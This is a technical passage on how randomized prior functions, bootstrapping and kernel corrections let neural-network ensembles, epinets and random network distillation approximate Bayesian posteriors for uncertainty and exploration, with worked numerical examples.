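Bootstrapped DQN did not bootstrap the data in these Atari runs. The algorithm can train each head on a random part of the data, but performance hardly depended on the size of that part, so the designers trained every head on all the data to save computation. The heads differed only because they started from different random weights and learned from their own predictions, which may have amplified the initial differences. In effect, the random initial weights served as the prior. Osband and colleagues warned in 2016 that this would not work in all situations and that a more rigorous prior might be necessary.

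### Algorithm 1

The randomized prior function, which Osband and colleagues introduced two years later, is such a prior. Their Algorithm 1 repeats four steps for each member $k$ of an ensemble:

1. Draw random starting weights for a trainable network $f_k$.
2. Perturb the training data, with Gaussian noise or a bootstrap.
3. Draw a random prior function $p_k$ and keep it fixed from then on.
4. Adjust the weights of $f_k$ by gradient descent so that the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits the perturbed data.

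In the experiments, $p_k$ is a second network with random weights, and the designer multiplies its output by a prior scale $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the members' predictions differ more before training, as a larger prior variance $\lambda$ does in the linear model.

To use the algorithm with DQN, each member learns from recorded steps, in which the learner took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. The member minimises

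$$\sum \Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(f_{\theta^-}+p\big)(s',a') - \big(f_{\theta}+p\big)(s,a) \Big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights $\theta$. The first two terms are the target, which replaces the label in ordinary regression. The prior function appears in both the target and the prediction.

Unlike the exact linear procedure, this one has no weight penalty, uses a bootstrap that includes each recorded step in a given member's training data with 50% probability, and trains each member on targets that depend on its own predictions.

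Osband and colleagues see an advantage in giving each ensemble member its own target. Suppose that state 1 always leads to state 2 without a reward, that there is no discount, and that one member values state 2 at 3 while another values it at −1. Each member trains on its own target, so their estimates for state 1 also become 3 and −1, and the uncertainty about state 2 carries over in full. Some other methods fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ to the target by minimising the expected squared difference between independent draws from the two. If the target has mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $s_Y^2$, this loss is $(\mu-\mu_Y)^2 + s^2 + s_Y^2$, which is smallest when $s^2=0$. These methods therefore give the value of state 1 zero variance, however uncertain the value of state 2 is.

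Passing on uncertainty consistently doesn't determine which posterior the members approximate. Fellows and colleagues argue that training on such targets gives a posterior over Bellman operators instead of value functions. A Bellman operator takes a candidate value function and returns the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. They prove that, under regularity conditions, this posterior concentrates on the true operator as data accumulate, or on the closest one the model can represent. Their framework can recover DQN with randomized priors, and they interpret the use of an older copy of the weights as a step of approximate inference. This Bayesian interpretation of the algorithm differs from the one the linear result suggests.

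In deep networks, Osband and colleagues prefer the additive form to the anchored form, which penalises the weights' distance from a random draw. A network has many weights but usually only a few outputs, so they consider it more sensible to express prior beliefs about the outputs. The starting weights also strongly affect how well gradient descent works and how the trained network generalises, and adding a separate function lets a designer change the prior without changing those weights. They also suspect that a penalty on the weights of a large network has little control over its output. Their experiments showed that the additive form gives better results, and they offer these reasons as likely explanations.

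Osband and colleagues do not regard the results for linear models and simple bandits as a "certificate of correctness" for complex settings. They are also "ambivalent" about whether the effect of the prior function is philosophically Bayesian.

### Chains, cartpole and Montezuma's Revenge

Their main experiment uses a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The learner starts in the top left corner and falls one row at each step, moving either left or right. Which of its two actions moves it right is chosen at random for each cell and stays fixed between episodes. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and the only positive reward is 1, for moving right at the right edge. A learner that always moves right gets a total of 0.99, and any other sequence of moves gets zero or less. Until the learner finds the reward, all of its experience therefore suggests that moving right is a mistake.

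A learner that explores with random actions needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes. At $N=20$ this is about a million, more than the limit of 500,000 that Osband and colleagues set. They tested problem sizes from 5 to 60 with ensembles of 20 small networks, repeating each run with five random seeds, and counted a problem as solved once the average regret per episode fell below 0.9. A learner can meet this lenient criterion by finding the reward in about one episode in ten.

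"Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning" compared three bootstrap ensembles: one without a prior, one that penalised weights for moving away from their random initial values, and one with additive prior functions. All three did much better than random exploration, but only the ensemble with additive priors scaled to large problems. Its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$, where $N$ is the grid's side length, so doubling $N$ required about eight times as many episodes. Changing the strength of the weight penalty made little difference. Larger ensembles did better, but the benefit soon levelled off.

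No member needs to get the whole route right for this to work. Suppose the learner has reached a certain row but never moved right from it, and that each of 20 members independently has an even chance of overvaluing that move. The probability that none of them overvalues it is about one in a million. Once the learner picks a member that does, it tries the move, and the same thing can happen in the next row. Finding the route by chance in a single episode would require 60 consecutive correct choices. The calculation is idealised, because members that train on the same steps are not independent, but it shows why a modest ensemble can be enough.

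Osband and colleagues also tried a learner that received a bonus for visiting states it had rarely visited. It scaled much worse than the ensemble with additive priors, even though they gave it the exact number of visits to each state.

The second task was cartpole swing-up, in which a learner moves a cart to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. It received a reward only while the pole was upright, nearly still and close to the centre, and a penalty of 0.1 each time it moved the cart. Of the methods tested, only the ensemble with additive priors ever earned a positive reward. The others included a bootstrap ensemble without priors and D4PG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control. When the prior scale was too small, the learner soon settled on not moving the cart. A scale that was too large made it slower to overcome the prior, although Osband and colleagues expected it to succeed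 eventually.

The last task was *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the learner played from screen pixels, with hundreds of steps between rewards even under perfect play. The learner again needed prior networks to explore successfully. This result is less certain than the others because it averages only three seeds and the ensemble members shared most of their network to save computation.

These experiments show that a prior function can make an ensemble explore, but they are a weak test of whether its spread matches the posterior. The designers chose tasks that penalize too little exploration, and they tuned the prior scale, settling on 10 for the chain problems. In 2016, Osband and colleagues themselves expected Bootstrapped DQN to work as long as its heads were at least as spread out as the correct posterior. An ensemble with too much spread could therefore also have passed these tests.

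### Why dropout fails as a posterior

The same paper argues that dropout, a popular alternative to ensembles, can't represent a posterior properly. Dropout switches off random units in a network at each training step. If a designer keeps it on after training, the network gives a slightly different prediction each time, and Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016 that these predictions approximate samples from a posterior.

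Osband and colleagues object that the spread of these predictions does not depend on the amount of data. Their lemma applies to a network trained to minimise its average loss plus a fixed penalty, with a fixed dropout rate. If we copy every observation a thousand times, the average loss stays the same for every setting of the weights, so the solution and the spread of the predictions don't change. If we treated the copies as new observations, the posterior would become much narrower.

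They work through a case in which $d$ units jointly estimate the average of some numbers, and each unit stays on with probability $p$. The standard deviation of the prediction divided by its mean is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}.$$

With 100 units and $p=0.5$, the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, whether the network is trained on ten numbers or ten million. If the true average is 3, the uncertainty never falls much below 0.3. If the observed average is 0, the uncertainty is also 0, even after a single observation.

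Suppose a learner uses dropout in place of posterior samples in a bandit where one arm succeeds half the time and another succeeds slightly more often. In any round, dropout may switch off all the units that estimate the better arm, in which case the learner may well choose the worse one. With ten units and $p=0.5$, the chance that all ten are off is about one in a thousand. This chance never shrinks, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

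Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived" and note that later work avoids its assumptions by adjusting the dropout rate to the data, though without a guarantee of how quickly the approximation improves. The argument also applies to some ensembles. If every member minimises its average loss plus a fixed penalty on the same unperturbed data, duplicating the data leaves every member unchanged, whether or not the members have prior functions. Label noise or a bootstrap avoids this problem, because each copy receives its own perturbation and the perturbations average out as the data grow.

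### Scoring joint predictions

The same group tests how well an ensemble approximates a posterior by looking at its joint predictions, which cover several labels at once. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) explains why with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. The correct prediction for a single flip, called the marginal prediction, is 50% heads for both coins. For two flips, the correct joint prediction for the fair coin gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 25%, while the one for the other coin gives two heads 50%, two tails 50% and a mixed result 0%. Only the joint prediction therefore distinguishes the noise in the fair coin's flips from the lack of knowledge about the other coin.

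The difference affects decisions. If a player wins a point for every head in 100 flips, always choosing the fair coin earns 50 points on average. If the player instead tries the unknown coin once, keeps it if it lands heads, and otherwise switches to the fair one, they earn 100 points half of the time and an average of 49.5 the other half, or about 75 overall.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, define a general class of models that can make such predictions. An epistemic neural network takes an ordinary input $x$ and a random index $z$, and changes in its output as $z$ varies express epistemic uncertainty. Its joint prediction for labels $y_1,\dots,y_\tau$ at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$ averages over the index:

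$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \int P_Z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \hat P(y_t \mid x_t, z).$$

An ensemble is the case where $z$ is the index of a randomly chosen member. Two members that predict heads with probabilities of 1 and 0 describe the unknown coin correctly, since averaging their predictions for two flips gives two heads a probability of ½. A single network that predicts 50% for each flip can only multiply the two probabilities, which gives 25%.

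Osband and colleagues prove that a model with a small marginal error can still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, whereas a small joint error leads to nearly optimal decisions in any problem whose reward depends on the jointly predicted labels. The second result follows from a standard inequality. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior's joint prediction to the model's is $\varepsilon$, then using the model's prediction to choose an action lowers the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Accurate joint predictions are therefore enough for good decisions, but a particular problem, such as a linear bandit, may require less.

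The Neural Testbed evaluates joint predictions on artificial problems. It generates a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units, uses it to label random points in the plane with one of two classes, and trains each method on some of those points. The method's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions for new points and the true probabilities, so lower is better. The results below average over several amounts of data and three levels of noise.

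| Method | One label | Ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble, random starting weights only | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods are almost indistinguishable on single labels, but on ten labels the ordinary ensemble is barely better than a single network, while the ensemble with prior functions closes 84% of the gap between a single network and Langevin sampling. Langevin sampling adds noise to gradient descent and would reach the exact posterior with unlimited computation, but it needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods even on these small problems. Bayes by Backprop, which fits a probability distribution to the network's weights, did no better than a single network. This group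 thinks such results justify judging methods by their predictions rather than by how Bayesian their construction looks.

The scores do measure closeness to the posterior, though indirectly. Dwaracherla and colleagues explain that the expected score has two parts: the divergence between the exact posterior's predictions and the method's, and the uncertainty that even the exact posterior would leave. The second part is the same for every method, so differences in score are differences in distance from the posterior's predictions. Since no method can beat the exact posterior on average, the ensemble with prior functions must be at least 0.068 away from it, the difference between 1.015 and 0.947. At that distance, the inequality above allows a loss of up to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it guarantees little about decisions. The evidence that these ensembles make good decisions is empirical.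 In a bandit whose rewards came from a neural network, Osband and colleagues found that a method's performance correlated strongly with its joint score but not significantly with its marginal score.

The Testbed also favours methods with a suitable prior, because the networks that generate the labels resemble those that learn from them. In the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, the prior functions even had the same architecture as the generating network. A designer working on a real problem has no known generating network to match. Osband and colleagues report that the results hold across a wide range of network widths and activation functions, which partly addresses this concern. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023), which evaluates a different method on the Testbed, describes the tasks as "small-scale and artificial" but uses them as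 a check before harder problems.

### What prior functions and the bootstrap each add

Researchers had disagreed about whether ensembles need prior functions or the bootstrap. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued in 2017 that random starting weights and shuffled data were enough, and Nixon and colleagues reported in 2020 that the bootstrap could make deep ensembles worse. Dwaracherla and colleagues replied that the 2020 study used small ensembles, data with little label noise, and marginal scores. They compared a plain ensemble, one with prior functions, and one with both prior functions and a bootstrap.

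In linear regression, larger prior draws can replace label noise only if the data inform every direction equally. The right factor for the prior variance is then approximately $1 + n\lambda/\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of observations, so the designer would have to increase the prior scale as data arrive. The bootstrap should matter most when some labels are much more reliable than others. Perturbing the data then makes members disagree more about inputs with unreliable labels.

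The experiments with neural networks mostly follow this pattern. On Testbed problems with 100 input dimensions, none of the ensembles clearly beat a single network on marginal predictions, but prior functions greatly improved joint predictions. The bootstrap added nothing when Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned the settings for each problem separately, but it helped when they used one setting for all problems. They then created unequal noise by changing a quarter of the training labels in one class to the other class. The bootstrap now improved joint predictions even with separate tuning, mainly at intermediate amounts of data. With very little data the prior dominates, and with a lot of data the posterior is narrow.

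When inputs have many dimensions, ten random inputs are so unlike each other that learning one label gives almost no information about the rest, and scoring joint predictions adds little to scoring marginal ones. The group therefore uses dyadic sampling, which picks two random inputs and draws all ten from those two, with repeats. A model that lacks knowledge about one of the two should then predict that the labels for repeats of that input will tend to agree.

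Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with training sets of 10 to 50,000 images. In ensembles of 100 networks, prior functions again made little difference to marginal predictions but substantially improved joint ones. In ensembles of ten, the advantage was smaller and the bootstrap added nothing. A bootstrap that dropped half of each member's data made the predictions worse, in line with the earlier criticism.

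When they corrupted a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes and trained on all 50,000 images, the ensemble with prior functions was hardly better than the plain one. This may be because random convolutional networks were ineffective priors for this problem. Adding a milder bootstrap, which dropped 10% or 25% of the data, clearly improved joint predictions, as prior functions had done on clean labels.

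The last test by Dwaracherla and colleagues was a linear bandit with four actions, two features and a different amount of noise for each action. The plain ensemble had by far the highest regret. Prior functions reduced it considerably, and adding perturbations to the data reduced it further. The test isolates the effect of each ingredient, but only under ideal conditions. They simulated an infinitely large ensemble by drawing new perturbations and solving the regression again in every round. With the correct settings, the version with both ingredients is exact Thompson sampling. The result is little evidence of how well a small ensemble works when its members keep the same perturbations throughout.

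### Replacing the ensemble with an epinet

Training 100 large networks is usually too expensive, and Osband and colleagues note that practical ensembles often have ten members or fewer. Their alternative is the epinet, a small network that a designer attaches to an existing one. The output is

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + g\big(\phi(x),z\big) + p\big(\phi(x),z\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the original network, $\phi(x)$ contains features from inside it, $g$ is a small trainable network and $p$ is a fixed random prior function. Each value of the index $z$ plays the role of one ensemble member, but all of them share the expensive part of the computation. Osband and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with Gaussian noise and suitable label perturbations, the epinet's predictions converge to the exact posterior as the number of dimensions of $z$ grows. They again call this result a sanity check.

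They tested the epinet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a pretrained network whose weights they kept fixed. The epinet's joint predictions were much better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, although the whole model had fewer parameters than two of those networks. Marginal predictions hardly changed. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found a similar advantage in joint predictions on test data that differed from the training data.

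On ImageNet, the competing ensemble consisted of independently trained networks without prior functions, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the prior from that of the epinet's design. The Testbed offers a closer comparison because it included ensembles with prior functions, and the epinet also made better joint predictions there for a given amount of computation.

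## The view that a trained network ensemble needs correction to be a posterior

The Neural Testbed measures how far an ensemble's predictions are from those of the exact posterior, but not why they differ. For networks with very wide hidden layers, the gap can be explained by a calculation. As the width goes to infinity, the outcome of training follows an exact formula, which also determines how predictions vary across an ensemble. He et al. and Zanger et al. base their case for a correction on this formula.

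### The two kernels of a wide network

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\varphi(b_i^\top x),$$

where $\varphi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and all the weights start as independent $N(0,1)$ draws. Before training, the output is a sum of many small random terms, so it becomes a Gaussian process as $n$ grows. Its covariance is the NNGP kernel, short for neural network Gaussian process:

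$$\kappa(x,x') = \mathbb E\big[\varphi(b^\top x)\,\varphi(b^\top x')\big].$$

This kernel describes the random functions that an ensemble starts from. A different one governs how the members learn. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), written $\Theta(x,x')$, is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs, taken with respect to all its weights. If $\Theta(x,x')$ is large, a training step that corrects the prediction at $x'$ also moves the prediction at $x$. For the network above, the limit is

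$$\Theta(x,x') = \kappa(x,x') + x^\top x'\;\mathbb E\big[\varphi'(b^\top x)\,\varphi'(b^\top x')\big].$$

The first term comes from the output weights $a_i$. The output is linear in these weights, so their gradients are the same hidden-unit values that determine $\kappa$. The second term comes from the weights $b_i$. In a deeper network, too, the last layer contributes exactly $\kappa$ and the earlier layers contribute the rest.

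Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, as the width grows, $\Theta$ stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. With so many units sharing the work, each weight only has to move slightly to change the output. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are its gradients at the start of training. If it trains on inputs $X$ with labels $y$ by gradient descent with very small steps, on squared error and without a penalty, it ends at

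$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the network's random initial function. Zanger and colleagues first print this formula with a minus sign in place of the plus, but their proof arrives at the correct version.

Suppose there is one training input $X$ and one test input $x$. Let $\Theta$ be 2 between each input and itself and 1 between the two, and let the corresponding values of $\kappa$ be 1 and 0.8. Suppose the training label is 2, and an ensemble member initially predicts −0.4 at $X$ and 0.1 at $x$. Training raises the prediction at $X$ by 2.4 to match the label. It raises the prediction at $x$ by half as much, from 0.1 to 1.3, because $\Theta(x,X)/\Theta(X,X)=1/2$.

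### Why the spread is not a posterior

Let $A(x)=\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$. The formula then becomes $f_\infty(x) = A(x)y + f_0(x) - A(x)f_0(X)$, in which only the initial function $f_0$ differs between members. Since $f_0$ has mean zero and covariance $\kappa$, the trained ensemble has mean $A(x)y$ and covariance

$$\Sigma(x,x') = \kappa(x,x') - A(x)\kappa(X,x') - \kappa(x,X)A(x')^\top + A(x)\kappa(X,X)A(x')^\top .$$

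A Gaussian process posterior with prior kernel $k$ and noiseless labels has covariance

$$k(x,x') - k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}k(X,x').$$

Bayes' rule uses one kernel both for the prior spread and for how an observation changes predictions elsewhere. But the trained ensemble takes its initial spread from $\kappa$ and its response to data from $\Theta$. If $\kappa = c\,\Theta$ for some constant $c$, the last three terms of $\Sigma$ combine into one and the result is a posterior with prior kernel $c\,\Theta$. He et al. credit Lee et al. with observing that the ensemble otherwise has no posterior interpretation.

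Before training, the ensemble has covariance $\kappa$, so for the trained ensemble to be a posterior, the prior kernel would have to be $\kappa$. After training on one observation, the ensemble's mean is the label multiplied by $\Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$. Bayes' rule gives this mean for every pair of inputs only if the prior kernel is proportional to $\Theta$. Both conditions can hold only if $\kappa$ is proportional to $\Theta$.

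For a fixed set of training inputs, we can still construct a prior that gives the ensemble's predictions. In the example, this prior could have variance 1 at the training input, variance 0.7 at the test input and covariance 0.5. But a different training input would require a different prior.

In the example, the mismatch also changes the variance. At the test input, the random part of a trained member's prediction is $f_0(x)-0.5f_0(x_1)$, which has variance $1 - 2(0.5)(0.8) + 0.25 = 0.45$. A Bayesian with prior $\kappa$ would subtract $0.8f_0(x_1)$ instead, leaving a posterior variance of $1-0.64=0.36$. With prior $\Theta$, the posterior variance would be $2-1/2=1.5$.

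| Distribution | Mean at the test input | Variance at the test input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | $0.5y$ | 0.45 |
| Ensemble with random prior networks | $0.5y$ | 0.90 |
| Posterior with the NTK as prior | $0.5y$ | 1.50 |
| Posterior with the NNGP kernel as prior | $0.8y$ | 0.36 |

### What a random prior network changes

The second row follows from a short calculation, which applies the formula for wide networks to the additive form of Osband and colleagues' Algorithm 1. With a prior network $p$, the trainable network $f$ has to fit $y-p(X)$, and the sum ends at

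$$f_\infty(x)+p(x) = \big(f_0+p\big)(x) + A(x)\big(y-(f_0+p)(X)\big).$$

This is the formula for a plain ensemble with $f_0+p$ in place of $f_0$. Because $p$ is not trainable, the gradients and $\Theta$ stay the same. If the two networks are independent, their covariances add, and $\kappa_f+\kappa_p$ replaces $\kappa$. The ensemble therefore samples from a posterior only if $\kappa_f+\kappa_p$ is proportional to $\Theta$. When $p$ has the same architecture and scale as $f$, the sum is $2\kappa$ and the variance in the example doubles from 0.45 to 0.90.

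Multiplying the output of $p$ by a prior scale $\beta$ gives a variance of $0.45(1+\beta^2)$, which reaches 1.5 at $\beta\approx1.5$. But at an input that both kernels treat as unrelated to the training input, the ensemble's variance is $1+\beta^2$ and the NTK posterior's is 2, so the correct scale there is 1. With $\beta\approx1.5$, the variance at that input would be about 3.3. Tuning the scale can therefore correct the overall size of the spread, but not how the spread varies across inputs.

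This also explains why the exact linear result doesn't carry over to wide networks. In a linear model, the prior function and the trained correction use the same features, and the prior function has a random weight for each one. In a wide network, the correction uses the gradients of every layer, but the random function has the covariance given by the last layer's gradients alone.

The size of the error depends on the architecture. For the one-hidden-layer network above, let $\varphi$ be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let the inputs be vectors of length 1. When the training and test inputs are far apart, at right angles, an ensemble with random prior networks has a variance of 0.92, close to the NTK posterior's 0.97. At 30 degrees, the ensemble's variance is 0.23 and the posterior's is 0.36, so the ensemble is too confident near the data.

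Depth makes the mismatch larger. In a ReLU network without bias terms, initialized to keep the signal's size constant across layers, every layer of weights contributes equally to $\Theta(x,x)$, so $L$ layers give $\Theta(x,x)=L\,\kappa(x,x)$. Where the data have little influence, matching the NTK posterior requires $1+\beta^2=L$, so a ten-layer network needs a prior scale of $\beta=3$.

The formula for randomized priors in He et al. contains $\kappa$ only once. They describe a method that anchors each ensemble member to its own starting weights, so the member's initial function serves as the prior draw. Their formula also includes label noise, but it still does not match the NTK posterior. With a noise variance of 1 in the example, the formula gives a variance of 0.69, while the NTK posterior has a variance of 1.67.

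### Bayesian deep ensembles

Training only the last layer is one known way to obtain an exact posterior. Both kernels are then $\kappa$, and each trained wide network is a sample from the NNGP posterior. However, this leaves most of the network at its random initialization.

He and colleagues instead keep all the layers trainable and add the variance that the initial function lacks, $\Theta-\kappa$. To construct each member, they

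1. draw starting weights $\theta_0$ for the network $f$;
2. draw a second, independent set of weights and set its last layer to zero, which gives a vector $\theta^*$;
3. add the fixed function $\delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^\top\theta^*$ to the output; and
4. train $f$ so that the sum $f+\delta$ fits the labels.

$\delta$ is a linear model with random weights whose features are the network's gradients with respect to the parameters of every layer except the last. Its covariance is therefore the part of $\Theta$ that comes from those layers. He et al. prove that, in the limit, $\delta$ is also independent of $f_0$, even though both use the same starting weights, so $f_0+\delta$ has covariance $\Theta$. Since $\delta$ is fixed, it doesn't change the gradients of the trainable network, and both kernels in the formula are now $\Theta$. The trained member is therefore a sample from the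 posterior with the NTK as the prior kernel.

In the example, $\delta$ has variance 1 at each input and covariance 0.2 between them. After training, it contributes $1-2(0.5)(0.2)+0.25=1.05$ to the variance at the test input, which raises the plain ensemble's 0.45 to the required 1.5. Computing $\delta$ takes one operation that common software libraries support, so the method needs little more computation than an ordinary ensemble. For noisy labels, He and colleagues add the label perturbation and weight penalty of Lemma 3, again with the starting weights as the anchor.

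They describe a variant that is exact at any width. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at a random set of weights and trains that. The trained approximation is a posterior sample under a prior whose kernel comes from the gradients of that finite network. This is the earlier result for fixed features, with the gradients as the features, so the variant does no feature learning.

He and colleagues also prove that, with noiseless labels, the NTK posterior is at least as uncertain as a plain ensemble, which is at least as uncertain as the NNGP posterior. This holds for each prediction and for every weighted sum of predictions. The NTK posterior is at least as uncertain as the plain ensemble because $\delta$ adds independent variance to it. The plain ensemble is at least as uncertain as the NNGP posterior because, for functions drawn with covariance $\kappa$, subtracting the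 NNGP posterior's multiple of the training values leaves the smallest possible variance, and a plain ensemble subtracts a different multiple. In the example, it subtracts 0.5 instead of the optimal 0.8, so the excess variance is $0.3^2=0.09$, the difference between 0.45 and 0.36.

The same ordering holds for their anchored version of randomized priors with noisy labels, but doesn't extend to the additive form with a free prior scale. In the example, any scale above about 1.5 makes the additive ensemble more uncertain than the NTK posterior.

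### How the correction performs in experiments

He and colleagues first tested ensembles on a small regression problem for which the exact posterior is available. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on 20 points in two clusters. The ensemble with anchored randomized priors and the corrected ensemble both had means close to the NTK posterior's mean, but only the corrected ensemble matched the posterior's variance. The other ensembles were too confident away from the two clusters.

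Corrected and plain ensembles were trained on the first 700,000 flights in a large set of flight delays from 2008, then tested on blocks of later flights. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse on flights soon after the training period and better on those from later in the year, when conditions had changed more.

The largest gain came when networks trained to classify handwritten digits were tested on both digits and letters, with every answer for a letter counted as an error. The corrected ensembles of ten networks made about 0.2% more errors on the digits. Across both sets of images, however, their error rate on predictions with at least 60% confidence was more than 15% lower than that of the alternatives, because they were much less confident about letters. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the corrected ensembles and the ensemble with additive randomized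 priors had the lowest errors on CIFAR-10, but no method clearly did better once the test also included pictures of house numbers.

These classification results depend on further choices. He and colleagues treated class labels as numerical targets so that they could use squared error, then used separate data to rescale the predictions into probabilities. They also tuned the size of the targets relative to the prior, and report that this setting can trade accuracy on familiar data against caution on unfamiliar data. The experiments are therefore evidence that the correction makes ensembles more cautious, but weaker evidence that its particular kernel is responsible. A plain ensemble with a larger random spread might also have been more cautious about the letters.

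### Random network distillation

Zanger and colleagues apply the same analysis to random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2019 as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs that takes little computation. The designer fixes a random target network $g$ and trains a second network, the predictor $u$, to match the target's outputs on the training inputs. The predictor is not trained to match the target elsewhere, so a large error $u(x)-g(x)$ suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

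RND is closely related to a random prior network. If we train $f+p$ on labels that are all zero, $f$ has to match $-p$. Replacing $p$ with $-g$ gives the RND error. Changing the sign of a Gaussian process with mean zero doesn't change its distribution, so the covariance of the RND error also contains a sum of two kernels. Zanger and colleagues prove that, when predictor and target have the same architecture, half the expected squared error equals the variance of a plain ensemble of infinitely wide networks. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.90 and half of it is 0.45. RND thus measures the spread of an ensemble without training one, but that spread is still not a posterior variance.

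Practical versions give both networks several outputs, or heads, which share their hidden layers. In the limit, the heads are independent despite the shared layers, because training doesn't change the features. Half the average squared error over $K$ heads then has the same distribution as the variance estimated from $K+1$ separate networks. The heads' independence depends on the limit, because training one head in a finite network changes features that all the others use.

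To obtain a posterior, Zanger and colleagues replace the random target with He and colleagues' gradient-based function. The error at the start of training then has covariance $\Theta$, and the error at the end is a draw from the NTK posterior with its mean removed. The RND network doesn't provide the posterior mean, which must be estimated separately. Adding one head's error to that estimate gives a posterior sample, so a network with 512 heads gives up to 512 independent samples.

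They tested whether the results hold approximately at finite width by training two-layer networks on ten points drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian. At 5,000 test points, they compared the variance of 512 separately trained networks with the errors of one RND model with 512 heads. The average discrepancy fell sharply as the layers widened, for both the standard and the Bayesian versions, and the trend was already present at widths used in practice. This confirms that RND can stand in for an ensemble on a small problem, but the experiment doesn't measure how far either method is from the posterior of a finite network that learns features. The analysis also assumes a fixed dataset, while RND is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where the learner's behaviour keeps changing the data.

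### A guarantee of conservative uncertainty

A guarantee for prior networks needs neither infinite width nor a match between kernels. Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, prove that errors in copying random prior functions do not underestimate the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian. As with RND, the method draws a random function $p$, trains a predictor $h$ on its values at the training inputs, and uses the remaining error as uncertainty. For noiseless observations, the central inequality is

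$$\mathbb E\big[(p(x)-h(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathrm{Var}\big[p(x)\mid p(X)\big].$$

The right side is the posterior variance for a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of $p$. The predictor only has access to $p(X)$, and no prediction based on $p(X)$ has a smaller expected squared error than the conditional mean, whose error is the posterior variance. Bad training or the wrong architecture can't bring the error below that. In the example, with $\kappa$ as the prior, the expected squared error is 0.36 for the best predictor and 0.90 for a wide network trained from random weights.

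The inequality assumes that the random functions come from the Bayesian's prior and that this prior is a Gaussian process. The posterior variance then depends only on the training inputs, so the values of $p$ can stand in for the real labels. With a non-Gaussian-process prior, surprising labels could make the Bayesian more uncertain, and a method that never uses the real labels wouldn't detect this.

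The inequality also holds for the average over many prior functions, so an estimate from a few can be too low. If the error is Gaussian and the predictor is the best possible, a single squared error falls below the posterior variance about 68% of the time. Averaging over ten functions only reduces this to about 56%. A practical estimate therefore needs a safety margin or a predictor worse than the best one.

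A method that always reports a huge uncertainty would satisfy the inequality without being useful, so Ciosek and colleagues also show that their uncertainty estimates converge to zero as data accumulate. In their experiments on image recognition, prior networks were better calibrated than deep ensembles and better at detecting unfamiliar images.

The guarantee depends on which posterior we compare with. The method is conservative relative to the NNGP posterior, because the RND error of 0.90 is well above that posterior's 0.36, but overconfident relative to the NTK posterior, whose value is 1.5.

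### Which posterior should an ensemble match?

Zanger and colleagues describe the NTK posterior as the exact posterior of an infinitely wide neural network. This is true of the linear model that such a network becomes during training, if each gradient feature receives an independent random weight. But a Bayesian could also use the distribution of the network's initial weights as the prior, as is common in Bayesian deep learning. Functions drawn from this prior have covariance $\kappa$, and conditioning on the data gives the NNGP posterior.

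By that standard, the correction increases the error in the variance. The plain ensemble's variance of 0.45 is already close to the NNGP posterior's 0.36, and the correction raises it to 1.5. Neither ensemble has the right mean. For a label of 2, both predict 1.0 on average, while the NNGP posterior predicts 1.6. The correction guarantees only consistency with a prior that happens to fit the way gradient descent generalises, and that prior may not be a reasonable belief about the task. He and colleagues acknowledge that one can't say in general when the more cautious predictions will help, because in practice every model is misspecified.

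The limit also removes feature learning, one of the main reasons to use deep networks. The small model $f(x)=abx$ shows how training normally changes the tangent kernel. The gradients with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $bx$ and $ax$, so the kernel is $(a^2+b^2)xx'$. If gradient descent starts at $a=b=1$ and fits a slope of 4, it ends at $a=b=2$, where the kernel is four times its original size. In the formula for wide networks, the kernel stays the same. Unlike a fixed kernel, a larger network can also change which inputs it treats as similar, for example by learning that two differently worded answers make the same mistake.

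Zanger and colleagues cite studies in which the theory predicts well how sufficiently wide modern networks behave, but they leave open how far their own results apply to networks that learn features. Regret bounds for neural bandits use a similar linear approximation.

### Comparisons with Markov-chain sampling

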